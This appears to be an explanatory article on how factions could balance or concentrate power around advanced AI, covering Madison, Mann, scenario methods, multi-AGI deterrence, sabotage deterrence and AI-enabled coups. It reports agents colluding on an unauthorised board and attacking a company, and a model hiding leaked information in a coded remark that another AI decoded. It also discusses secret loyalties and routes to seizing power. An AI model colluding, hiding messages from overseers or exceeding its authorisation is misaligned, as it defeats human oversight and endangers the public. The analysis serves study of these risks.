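# How rival human factions could form a balance of power around an advanced AI system

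## Factions, levers and balances of power around an AI system

Several groups usually have some say in what an advanced AI system does. A company trains it, investors and customers pay for it, a government makes the rules and may want the system for its own use, and the public lives with the results. These groups want different things, and writers on AI disagree about where their rivalry would lead once the systems become powerful enough to decide the fate of a country. Some expect the groups to hold one another in check, some expect one group to shut out the rest, and others expect the AI systems themselves to gain control while people compete over them.

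Suppose one company owns a model well ahead of any other. Its chief executive wants to sell it widely and keep the lead. The head of state wants it for intelligence work and military planning, and would be glad if its answers favored the government. Many of the staff who train it object to surveillance work. Voters worry about their jobs, and many would like AI development to slow down. None of these people can get their way alone. The chief executive can order a new version but needs the staff to train it. The head of state can threaten the company but has few engineers who know the system. The staff can refuse or resign, but the existing model keeps running after they leave. Voters have a say at elections, which come every few years.

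*Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI*, an early-2025 post on the Alignment Forum, describes a narrower version of the same contest. A highly capable system has shown worrying tendencies, and a small committee of officials, company representatives or both must vote either to shut it down for more safety training or to keep it running to build its successor. The outcome depends on who sits on the committee and what information reaches them.

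### Faction, balance and concentration

The word "faction" comes from an older argument about republics. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), a defence of the proposed United States Constitution, James Madison defined a faction as any number of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest that conflicts with the rights of others or the lasting good of the community. He traced factions to differences of opinion and attachment to rival leaders, but thought their most common and durable source was the unequal distribution of property, which divides creditors from debtors and landowners from manufacturers.

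For AI systems, "faction" needs a more neutral definition than Madison's, under which a faction is always in the wrong. Here it means a group of people with a shared interest who act together to steer a system against the wishes of others, whether or not they are right. Employees who refuse to build a surveillance tool are a faction, and so are the ministers who want it.

Madison worried most about majority factions because he thought ordinary voting would defeat a minority. A minority might obstruct the government, he argued, but it could not carry out its plans constitutionally. With an AI system, a minority is the greater worry, because the people with direct access to the model may number only a few dozen and don't need a vote to change it.

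A camp of opinion is looser than a faction. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay of September 2023, sorts the public debate into "doomsayers" who fear extinction, "reformers" who fear present harms such as biased policing software, and "warriors" who argue from national security and competition. Most members of these camps cannot change any particular AI system. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whom the essay places among the warriors, can do so because they run companies.

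A balance of power is a state in which no faction can impose its will on the rest, because the others are both able and willing to stop it. Staff who could halt a training run, for example, may let it go ahead if they would lose their shares in the company by halting it, and an executive who knows this has little to fear from them. A concentration of power is a state in which one person or small group can make the important decisions and no one is able to stop them. In some situations, the others are able to resist but lack the will, or don't know there is anything to resist. These situations fit neither definition, though they can look exactly like a balance of power on an organisation chart.

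### The levers

A lever is a way to change what an AI system does or whom it serves. The main levers differ considerably in how fast they work, how precise they are and how easily a faction can lose them.

| Lever | What its holder can change | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and written specification | The model's lasting habits and values | The developer's leadership and research staff |
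| Instructions at deployment | Behaviour in one product or for one customer | The developer; businesses that build on the model |
| Model weights | Everything about a copy of the model | The developer; anyone, once it publishes them |
| Computing power | Whether and how fast a model can train or run | Data-centre owners, chip suppliers, governments through export rules |
| Access rights | Who may use which version | The developer, sometimes under government limits |
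| Procurement | Which uses bring in money | Government departments and large firms |
| Law | What all the others may do | Legislatures, executives, courts |
| Public opinion | What politicians and companies dare to do | Voters, users, the press |

Developers shape a model first through training. They choose the material it learns from, reward some kinds of answer over others, and may write a specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story about an invented company, describes one such document. It combines a few vague goals, such as assisting the user and obeying the law, with a long list of specific dos and don'ts, and the company uses other AI systems to train the model on it. The company cannot then check whether the training worked, only observe that the model seems to comply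 so far. Whoever writes the specification therefore has great influence over the model but little precise control over how it behaves. A faction that wins the dispute over the wording may not get the behaviour it wrote down, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it did.

Deployment instructions are a weaker lever than training. The developer, or a business that builds a product on the model, writes instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Either can change them in minutes, and a later edit can reverse the change just as quickly. The instructions work only to the extent that the model's training leads it to follow them.

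The weights are the numbers that training produces, and in practice they are the model. Someone with a full copy and enough chips can run it, retrain it and discard the original developer's instructions. In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence officers plan to steal a file of several terabytes, and their superiors wonder whether to take the current model or wait for a better one, because the theft will probably work only once. Publishing the weights is just as hard to reverse. In one ending of *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, a company releases its weights with safeguards against malicious retraining. A research collective breaks the safeguards within months, and the company cannot recall the copies.

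Model weights are useless without chips to run them. CFG warns that power may concentrate among those who control the supply chain, including chip suppliers, data-centre owners and developers. Computing power is also the easiest lever for a state to seize by force or decree, because a data centre is large, stays in one place and uses a lot of electricity. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* sketches a scenario in which the United States government takes over major data centres for a single project by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

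Whoever controls access to a model decides who may use it and in which version, which also gives them some control over public opinion. A developer can sell a weaker version and keep the strongest for its own researchers. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* points out that the public may then never learn what the strongest systems can do, and so may not become alarmed about, for example, losing jobs.

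A large customer has leverage through procurement because it can ask for special terms and threaten to take its business elsewhere. The fictional Department of Defense in *AI 2027* expands its contracts for cyber operations, data analysis and research, though its own purchasing rules slow the work.

Law can override most of the other levers. A government can forbid a use, compel disclosure, restrict chip exports or take a company into state ownership. But legislation is slow, and companies lobby to shape it. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* reports that large American firms pleaded to keep their general-purpose systems out of the strictest category of Europe's AI rules. The essay also argues that the regulation Altman and Zuckerberg favoured would protect the leading firms from start-ups because it would be expensive to comply with.

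Public opinion affects an AI system only by changing what other actors do. In explaining how it built its scenarios, CFG set a high threshold for a public backlash. Over 70% of people in the United States, Europe and China would have to favour a complete halt to AI progress. It treated the backlash as an "upstream" cause, which matters because it makes an international agreement, or an end to ever-larger training runs, more likely.

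When there is a single leading model, the chief executive holds the most levers and the fastest ones. The head of state's levers are slower but can be used to take control of the fast ones. The staff own no lever outright, but training depends on their skill, so they have a veto as long as the company cannot replace them. That veto weakens as AI systems take over research. Voters hold one lever, which affects the model only through two intermediaries.

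### One system or several

A "balance of power in AI" can mean two quite different arrangements. In one, many factions each try to steer a single system. In the other, there are several systems, each tied to its own faction.

Factions that share one AI system restrain each other by withholding a signature, a password, a budget or a week's work. The balance fails when one faction can operate the system without the others, and nobody outside then has a system of similar strength to oppose it. Factions with separate systems restrain each other roughly as states do, by the threat of retaliation. That balance fails when one system pulls far ahead or the owners strike a bargain among themselves. This second arrangement also gives less protection to everyone else. For example, five companies might each be too strong for the other four to subdue, while nobody inside each company can overrule its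 chief executive.

CFG sorts its scenarios partly by whether advanced development has one dominant actor or several competitors and, in its methodology, defines a "clear front-runner" as a developer at least a year ahead of the rest. These are useful measures of how many leading systems there are, but they do not measure how many people can steer each one, so counting developers is not enough to determine which arrangement exists.

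*Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* lists several possible stable futures. In one, a single superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human, follows human instructions, which might come from a government, a shadow government, the population of a nation or a worldwide democratic process. The technology could be identical in all four cases, but the politics would be very different. In another, people control several superintelligent systems that act in an economy much like the present one. Somebody must still keep every one of those systems from harming humans.

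### Mann's four sources of power

A faction struggling over an AI system brings resources from outside it. *The Sources of Social Power*, sociologist Michael Mann's history of power in human societies, offers a standard way to sort these resources. Mann defines power as the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and identifies four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. Ideological power comes from the human need for meaning and for shared norms and rituals. Economic power comes from organising how people extract, transform, distribute and consume the produce of nature. As Domhoff summarises in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, military power is organised physical violence, while political power belongs to the state and consists mainly of regulating a territory and settling disputes within it.

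Mann treats military power as separate from the state, though many theorists combine the two. Domhoff gives his historical reasons, among them that early states had little military capability and that most later ones did not control every armed force in their territory. The reason most relevant to AI is that an army usually remains a separate institution even under a government's official command, which is how officers can overthrow politicians. A contract between an AI company and a defence ministry may therefore strengthen the generals without strengthening the elected government to the same degree.

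Each of the four sources of power can also be used to gain another, as when money buys political influence or an army seizes a state. But this takes effort. The chief executive of a rich AI company, for example, cannot have anyone arrested. Mann holds that no single source can determine the overall structure of a society.

Each kind of power in the scheme has until now needed other people, and AI could reduce that need. Owners have needed workers. If AI systems do a growing share of the work, income shifts from wages to capital, which far fewer people hold, whichever firm in the supply chain ends up with the profit. Commanders have needed soldiers willing to obey, and drone forces reduce the number required. Rulers have needed officials, who can stall an order they think unlawful. Movements and churches have needed persuasive people, and AI systems now write, recommend and keep users company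 on a large scale. Political power tends to come last, because those who have money, force or a following can use them to get it.

All four sources describe the same mechanism, in which a leader who needs fewer people has to bargain with fewer people. The argument assumes that AI replaces human labour, whereas most earlier technology complemented it, and that AI systems reliably do what their operators want. If the second assumption is false, a leader who replaces people with AI still can't be sure that orders will be carried out.

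Mann distinguishes collective power, which people gain by cooperating, from distributive power, which some people exercise over others. He argues that science has hugely increased collective power, but that scientists have very little distributive power because they put their work at the service of other power holders. He gives nuclear power as an example. Ralph Schroeder, whose view Mann discusses, disagrees and treats science as an autonomous structure alongside the market and the state. If Mann is right, AI researchers' veto will probably be weaker than their importance to the work suggests.

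### What a scenario can show

Nobody has yet seen factions struggle over a system that could run an army or an economy, so much of the writing on the subject consists of scenarios. Kokotajlo and colleagues extended trends in computing power and test scores, ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a developing crisis, and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again. CFG's team used a more mechanical method, listing 25 factors, cutting them to nine, and treating each as either happening or not, which gives 512 combinations. They discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and had 20 outside experts criticise the drafts.

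Writing scenarios is a good way to expose gaps in an argument. Anyone who writes a story in which a general takes over a leading model has to say which lever he used and why the people who could have stopped him did not. Critics can also notice endings that the writers missed. CFG at first assumed that a state-backed arms race would end in acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that the rival powers might instead settle into a long standoff, and the team wrote both endings.

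A coherent story can still be improbable, and a detailed one is less probable than it feels. If a path has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole path has about an 11% chance (0.8^10). Each added detail lowers that chance further, even when it makes the story easier to believe.

By the same arithmetic, showing that a story is unlikely doesn't show that its ending is unlikely, because other paths may lead there. If a third of the remaining futures also reach that ending, its chance is about 40%, even though the story as told will probably never happen. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* criticizes both sides of the debate over AI risk for refuting each other's particular stories, when what matters is how many of all the possible stories end badly. The post also recommends that forecasters mark which parts of a scenario are guesses and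 separate chance events from ignorance. It puts a 70% probability on self-replicating AI systems spreading through cloud servers before 2030, but acknowledges that any number for the damage would mostly reflect its author's ignorance.

Readers can't estimate probabilities by counting scenarios. CFG declined to assign likelihoods to its scenarios, and it left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, explaining that these were less useful for policy rather than unlikely. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, were among the experts CFG consulted, so agreement between the two projects is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

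Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommends reading it both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to win converts. The case for reading it as a forecast rests largely on a scenario that Kokotajlo published in 2021. According to *AI 2027*, that scenario got many things wrong but correctly predicted chatbots that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on chip exports. Those successes concern technology and one kind of trade policy, so they give much less reason to trust a forecast of who will end up in control.

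## The view that rival factions will check one another

People who expect a balance of power base their argument on the factions' distrust of one another. Neither the head of state nor the chief executive of the company with the leading model wants the other to have sole control of that model, and many of the company's staff would object to either having it. The argument requires only that each would rather share control than see a rival take all of it, even if none of them cares about the public.

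The factions also depend on one another, because each controls something the others need. A faction that tries to take full control of the system loses the others' contributions, at least for a while, and a long fight could let a foreign competitor catch up. Shared rules therefore look better to every faction than a fight for control. The factions might agree, for example, not to put a new version into use until the board, a government office and a staff committee have all approved it.

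On this view, the rules last because each party protects its own share of power. The staff committee may not care about the government's right of approval, but it can see that a chief executive who ignores the government may later ignore the staff too.

A rough calculation shows why factions of similar strength would accept such a deal. Suppose sole control is worth 100 to each of two factions, an equal share is worth 50, and each side loses 10 if they fight, whoever wins. With even odds, fighting is worth 40 on average (half of 100, minus 10), so both do better by sharing. If one side's chance of winning rises above 60%, it does better by fighting than by splitting control equally, so it will either fight or demand more than half.

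### Madison's argument

Madison worked out the political version of this argument in two essays before the Constitution took effect. In *The Federalist 10*, he argued that the only ways to deal with the harm factions do are to remove their causes or control their effects. Removing the causes would mean abolishing liberty, which he thought worse than faction itself, or giving every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests, which he thought impossible. He didn't expect good character to solve the problem either, because enlightened statesmen would not always be in charge, and moral and religious motives restrain people less as more of them join in a wrong.

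He relied instead on the size of the republic. A large republic contains more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing everyone else. If a majority does share one, its members will find it harder to discover their strength and act together. People who know their purpose is unjust also distrust one another, and the distrust grows with the number of people who must agree.

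This last point is reassuring about a plot that needs hundreds of engineers and officials, but much less so about one that needs only a dozen people and an obedient AI system. The smaller kind of plot is the worry behind AI-enabled coups, which are illegitimate seizures of power in which AI systems replace human supporters. The argument from size also fits AI poorly if only a handful of companies can build the strongest models, because those companies would resemble the small republic, where Madison expected factions to combine easily and oppress others.

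In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison argued that each branch of government should have a will of its own. Its members should therefore have as little say as possible in appointing members of the other branches, and should not depend on those branches for their pay. Each office-holder also needs the legal means to resist the other branches and a personal reason to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who cares mostly about his own standing will still defend the Senate's powers, because his standing depends on them.

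At an AI company, a safety board whose members the chief executive can appoint and dismiss has no will of its own, and neither does an outside auditor whom the company chooses and pays. Employees can refuse to work on a launch, but those with large shareholdings fail Madison's test of motive because they have a financial interest in the launch.

Madison expected the legislature to dominate the other branches, so he wanted to split it into two houses and strengthen the executive. He doubted that an absolute veto would be enough, though it seemed the natural defence for a president. A president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Madison proposed giving the weaker house of the legislature some reason to side with the executive. In the same way, a weak regulator might last longer with an ally inside the company than with a formal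 power to shut it down.

James Madison argued in Federalist No. 51 that where no government exists, even strong individuals submit to one because they can't be sure of staying strong. He thought powerful factions would gradually come to want a government that protected all parties for a similar reason. A company with the best AI model today may be in second place next year, so it has a reason to support rules that protect the runner-up. But this reasoning does not apply to a faction that expects to stay ahead permanently, and a sufficiently powerful AI system could give a faction good grounds to expect that.

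Madison also considered placing a power above the factions that did not depend on them, such as a hereditary monarch. He thought this would be precarious protection, because such a power might side with the majority against the minority or turn against both. The same objection would apply to an AI system that the factions installed as an impartial judge.

### Many systems holding one another in check

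Some writers apply this reasoning to the AI systems themselves. In one version, from an online discussion of the views of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum who fears centralised power, there are a hundred artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Most governments have one, as do some companies and rich individuals, and everyone else rents a version with limits on the values they can give it. Any one AGI could in theory destroy everything, but the other 99 would oppose it and would stop anyone from creating a system likely to try. Wars would be rare because the systems would know in advance who would win, so the weaker would give way.

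On this view, no system should have more than half of the total power, and preferably none should have more than a fifth. Smaller shares give more protection because a coalition then needs more members to reach a majority. It needs 51 if a hundred systems hold 1% each, but only three if five systems hold 20% each.

Critics in the same discussion doubted that such a world would last more than a few years. They expected attack to be easier than defence, and they expected owners to race to improve their systems because none could be sure the others weren't doing the same. Deterrence also requires knowing who attacked, and a clever attacker could hide its role or frame someone else. A defender of the view replied that the systems would merge their interests rather than fight, because war wastes resources they could have divided. That would keep the peace among the systems, but a merger that gave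 each party a share in proportion to its strength would offer little to anyone without power.

*Gaming the Future*, a book by Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson, develops the idea at greater length. Duettmann's updated version (2024) proposes voluntary cooperation as the basic rule between humans, institutions and AI systems, because it requires no agreement about ultimate values. The book's chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, describes civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, in which people and institutions with different goals solve problems by making requests of one another. The chapter favours fitting AI systems into that arrangement over building a single powerful system and hoping it has the right goals. It argues that an AI system that is only a small part of the whole has an interest in keeping the rules, because they let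 it benefit from everyone else's work.

Proponents of this view take the United States Constitution as their model. It gave officials only the power they needed for their jobs and set institutions against one another, which made government slower but tyranny less likely. The chapter cites *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on nanotechnology and AI, remarks that AI systems can control one another just as institutions do. It also quotes Sam Altman's expectation that very many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor. Altman's company sells AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in a future with many of them.

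In this arrangement, the systems check one another's work as well as threaten one another, which distinguishes it from simple deterrence among a hundred owners. A ministry could ask one model to write the control software for its drones, then ask models from two rival companies to look for hidden instructions in the code. Each rival company would gain from exposing a competitor, so a conspiracy would require all three to keep quiet.

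Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a blog post responding to the book, suggests that AI systems might succeed in conspiring. It argues that the Constitution works partly because politicians have a limited ability to collude, and that AI systems may be much better at it. They could exchange information in richer forms than words and perhaps inspect each other's code. The post compares humans to cats, which have trained people to feed them but can't influence agreements between owners and veterinarians to spay them. It adds that a better balance of power among humans does little for chimpanzees.

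During a July 2026 cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 joined the attack. The agents all came from one developer and were working in the same evaluation, so the incident is strong evidence that separating copies of a system may fail, but much weaker evidence that models from rival companies would cooperate.

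Drexler's proposals for preventing collusion, which Bayesian Investor reviews, would have developers use several different systems to suggest answers and several others to criticise them, so that one honest critic can foil a deception. Developers would also give each system only the information its task requires, and no memory of earlier tasks. Bayesian Investor considers the drawbacks bearable but doubts that a typical developer would accept them, and gives the approach a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution. That estimate is one blogger's guess, but the point about incentives is stronger, because a company racing its competitors saves money by using one model for everything.

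### AI as a centre of power in its own right

These arguments all assume that somebody knows where the power is. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that law makes this hard to see because it treats AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure. European rules, for example, borrow heavily from product safety law and focus on how people use a system, but by then its developer has already made the most important design choices.

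One proposed framework treats certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises. It classifies them by function and explicitly leaves aside whether they are conscious or deserve rights. A system that screens job applicants, decides on loans and selects what people read affects their lives much as an institution does. The framework divides power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds and examines how each moves among the four actors. Unlike Mann's scheme, it splits influence over what people believe into epistemic and narrative power.

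Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors want to divide authority among the four actors and among several levels of government, on the model of federalism and the separation of powers. This would help a faction notice when a rival is gaining influence through a system without formally controlling anything. They restrict the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies because the checks depend on a government that can distribute power.

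Calling AI a separate actor also risks excusing the organisations that use it. If a bank's lending model turns down every applicant from one district, the bank is exercising most of the power, but a law that assigned the decision to the AI system might let the bank avoid blame. The framework is more useful where no person chose the outcome, or where many organisations rely on the same model and none can see its combined effect.

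### Deterrence by sabotage

A balance between countries could rest on the threat of sabotage. A proposal from March 2025 is called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this proposal, when one country gets close to building a system that would let it dominate the others, a rival cannot safely wait, because it might be unable to retaliate once the system is running. Before then, the rival can still hack the training run or, in the extreme case, attack the data centres. The leading country knows this and holds back. The proposal's supporters contrast it with three alternatives: removing all restraints on development, trusting every country to stop voluntarily at a danger threshold, and concentrating development in one government-led project.

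Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas sabotage has to succeed before the rival's project does. The saboteur therefore needs good and timely intelligence. It may attack a harmless project if it overestimates the rival's progress, and it will act too late and lose if it underestimates that progress.

The Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same incentive. Its chapter warns that in a world with several nuclear powers, a country that believes a rival is about to take over has reason to strike first, even if the belief is false and a system capable of a takeover is impossible to build. The chapter concludes that no takeover should ever look plausible. Sabotage deterrence assumes that countries will get close to the point where a takeover looks plausible and that fear will stop them there. Both could be partly right,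 since the threat may discourage a race most of the time and make the remaining crises more dangerous.

Countries would also have to agree roughly on what counts as getting close. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, interviewed senior national security leaders about AI and deterrence. A central theme was deep technical uncertainty, which allowed for radically different and often incompatible views of the future. Two governments with incompatible views could disagree about whether the same data centre was a threat.

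### Ball's objection

The most serious objection comes from Dean Ball, who shares the goal and helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new team at OpenAI called Strategic Futures. In August 2026 he launched the team's blog with *Introducing Intelligence Age*, which also appeared in his newsletter as *These Parchment Barriers*. The newsletter title uses Madison's term for limits that exist only on paper. Ball writes in a personal capacity, but his employer is one of the companies that a balance of power would have to restrain.

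Ball argues that rulers have depended on taxpayers as well as soldiers and officials, because people's wages and production paid for the state. If data centres supplied that revenue and machines did the work of the soldiers and officials, the public would have little or no bargaining power. Elections could continue throughout, so he thinks the problem goes deeper than defending democratic procedures.

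A court that orders a president to stop an unlawful operation has no army to enforce the order. The order works because the president needs officers, clerks and taxpayers, and they take it as a reason to refuse. If the operation runs on AI systems that follow the president's instructions, nobody is in a position to refuse, even though the law is unchanged. Madison called dependence on the people the primary control on government and treated the separation of powers as an additional precaution.

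Ball's argument weakens the case for a balance between rulers and the public more than the case for a balance among rulers. Two governments with automated armies can still deter each other, and a chip supplier can still refuse to deliver, but workers whose labor nobody needs gain no leverage by withholding it. Automation could therefore leave a stable balance of power among a few dozen people and exclude everyone else.

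He wants a balance in which no actor or small group can dominate the rest. He compares the arrangement the American founders wanted to a solar system, with large and small bodies held in place by opposing forces. He does not propose spreading power as widely as possible, since a world in which any malicious individual could easily harm thousands or millions of people would also be out of balance. He cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence that some risks do not start with malicious people, and decentralisation will not remove those risks.

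He turns this into policy through six principles. People should keep their autonomy in using AI, even if this somewhat reduces security and growth, and should answer for misuse. Collective action should be narrow and limited to a small class of serious risks. Law should favour individuals and small organisations where it can, and human institutions should keep the leading role in world affairs. The most concrete principle, "bounded legibility", requires that high-stakes actions by an AI system be traceable to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation, but lets people remain anonymous in many other uses.

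Ball admits that the six principles conflict with one another and that his team has more questions than answers. Traceability would help rivals and courts see who did what. But none of the principles gives ordinary people something new that rulers need from them, and Ball's own diagnosis implies that ordinary people need this. The principles are also written limits as they stand.

### How defenders of checks reply

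*Gaming the Future* had conceded much of Ball's point before his essay came out. An earlier chapter, Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, observes that human enforcers create friction because they can refuse orders. After the Nuremberg trials, societies came to expect individuals to disobey clearly illegitimate orders, but machines won't do so unless someone designs them to. The chapter cites two Soviet officers whose judgment may have prevented nuclear war. Vasili Arkhipov vetoed his submarine captain's decision to launch during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Stanislav Petrov disregarded a false warning of incoming missiles in 1983. The chapter predicts that governments will deploy automated enforcement before anyone knows how to build machines that refuse orders as these officers did.

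They propose replacing the reluctant soldier with a network of automated defences whose parts are "mutually suspicious" and watch each other as well as the outside world. If one part goes rogue, the rest must be able to gather enough force to stop it. They prefer this to a world government, which would attract people who want power and would fail everywhere at once if the wrong person captured it. They are uneasy about their proposal, which needs an extraordinary amount of surveillance, and offer it only in case automated enforcement turns out to be unavoidable.

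A network of AI systems that check one another answers Ball's objection only if different people own the systems. A thousand drones that check one another do not constrain a government that can update all of them. The network moves the power to refuse orders from soldiers to whoever controls the separate systems, so the public benefits only if it controls some of them, perhaps through local governments or courts.

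Others want to give people outside the leading companies the means to compete. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but objects to letting a handful of companies decide who can work on the most advanced systems. He calls for a research commons with enough money to compete with those companies. This would preserve a group of experts who understand the strongest systems and do not depend on the companies for their pay, which is close to what Madison wanted for judges. It would do less for people with no technical skills. Whoever funded the commons would also gain influence over it.

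### What a balance would need

A balance between unequal factions can hold only if the weaker ones together can make a takeover fail or not worth attempting. *Welcome New Players* gives a rough limit: voluntary cooperation is in danger once one entity is nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. Whether this happens depends largely on how quickly the leader improves. Bayesian Investor explains that people who think AI can easily avoid the flaws of human intelligence expect a large advantage for whoever builds such an AI first, while people who think human reasoning is already close to ideal expect that a modest alliance could defeat any single system. A faction's current share of computing power is a poor guide to its future strength if its next model can improve the one after it.

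To check one another, the factions also have to see what the others are doing. Large data centres are hard to hide, but new training methods and secret instructions are not. *Welcome New Players* describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI system had unfavourable inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. When asked for investment advice, it replied with a remark about clouds on the horizon. Human readers found the remark cryptic, but a second AI system decoded it and changed its investment decision. The chapter suggests cryptographic tools that would let outside evaluators see a model's test results without seeing the model, which might persuade rivals to accept inspection. These tools are still too expensive for large-scale use, and an inspection covers only the version that the company submits.

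Even factions that can see a takeover coming may decide not to stop it. In the example with a hundred systems, each of the other 99 owners would prefer that the remaining 98 take the risk, and the ambitious owner could offer a few of them a share of the proceeds for staying out. Madison's remedy was to tie each office-holder's private interest to the powers of the office, so that he would lose something personally by giving way. Staff with large shareholdings would instead gain personally by giving way, and they keep their veto only as long as the company needs them.

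## The view that one faction will take control

A coup normally needs many people to hold the airport, guard the broadcaster and keep the ministries running afterwards, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn the other side. Writers who expect one faction to take control of advanced AI think a plotter may soon be able to do without these people. The fullest case for this view is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar.

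The paper starts from leaders' dependence on soldiers, officials and workers, which Ball later described. One of its examples of officials checking a leader is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973. President Richard Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him, and his attorney general and then the deputy resigned rather than do it. The third official in line complied, but the whole country heard about the resignations. An AI system that simply followed instructions would not resign or alert anyone.

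### The size of an AI workforce

The paper is about AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots. As the paper acknowledges, these are far beyond the systems of early 2025. A company with such systems could run many copies at once, between 1 and 10 billion by 2030 according to the description of one of the paper's diagrams. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, almost five times the 1,800 hours of an average American worker, so a single project's AI systems would be equivalent to between 5 and 50 billion people.

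A footnote gives a much wider range of 5 million to 50 billion workers, which corresponds to 1 million to 10 billion copies. Most of the spread probably comes from uncertainty about the human brain's processing speed, for which the paper uses figures from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. A project with 10^23 operations per second could run 10 billion copies at the low figure (10^23 / 10^13) and 1 million at the high one (10^23 / 10^17).

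The estimate assumes that the AI systems do as much useful work per operation as a brain does, and that companies' computing power keeps growing until 2030. It also counts only labour, although a billion copies of one expert share blind spots and may all have to wait for the same experiment to finish or the same factory to open.

The argument doesn't depend on there being billions of AI workers. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Even the lowest figure in the footnote would give one company's leaders more workers than both combined, and they wouldn't have to persuade any of them that the work was right.

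### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought sees three ways such a workforce could make a coup easier. The most visible is that a leader demands AI systems loyal to him personally. He may have a respectable reason, since heads of state often command the armed forces by law. In one of the paper's examples, an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis and, without anyone intending to prepare a coup, trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which comes first, so the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations.

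A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one person while appearing to serve the official purpose. An AI system with a secret loyalty resembles a spy, except that thousands of copies can share the same allegiance. According to the paper, the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, because the company's systems will help to build their successors and could pass the loyalty on until it reaches the systems an army buys. The paper's assessment in 2025 was that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would be very difficult.

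The remaining danger is that a few people keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. Developing advanced AI costs so much that few organisations attempt it, and a government might merge them. A company whose AI systems do its research might also get far ahead of its competitors. Executives or officials in the leading project could then reserve the best version for their own use, citing security.

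Each of these dangers makes the others worse. A chief executive who has replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems doesn't need human help to create a secret loyalty. If he alone has the strongest model, outside auditors must examine it with weaker tools. A head of state with exclusive access to such a model could ask it how to get systems loyal to him into the armed forces, and which existing systems would support him.

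### Routes to a seizure of power

The paper describes several ways a faction could use these advantages to take control of a state. For each one, the table lists the groups that would have to overlook it or give in for it to succeed.

| Route | What it requires | Who would have to miss it or give way |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Autonomous forces that put one person's orders first | Senior officers, legislators, courts |
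| Secret loyalty in military systems | An army that buys from a compromised AI project | Auditors, military testers |
| Hacking | Autonomous forces with shared weaknesses, and one group far ahead in cyber capabilities | The defenders of military networks |
| Secret build-up of weapons | AI systems that can design and manufacture weapons without staff | Intelligence agencies, regulators |
| Gradual removal of checks | A leader with far better AI for strategy, persuasion and law than anyone else | Voters, opposition parties, courts |

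A plotter could seize power while controlling only part of an army. Some of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 needed only a few battalions because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Coups also tend to succeed when their success looks inevitable. In one of the paper's scenarios, officers take over an AI system that most of their colleagues consult and use it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support.

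A faction could take control gradually, without using soldiers. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff, such as the power to investigate and prosecute minor offences. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use these powers against every opponent while leaving supporters alone. The paper also compares tax revenue from AI companies to oil revenue, which tends to make governments less accountable.

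A faction that took over one government would still be far from controlling the world. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. To gain global control, the faction would need its AI advantage to keep growing after the coup.

### The Oversight Committee

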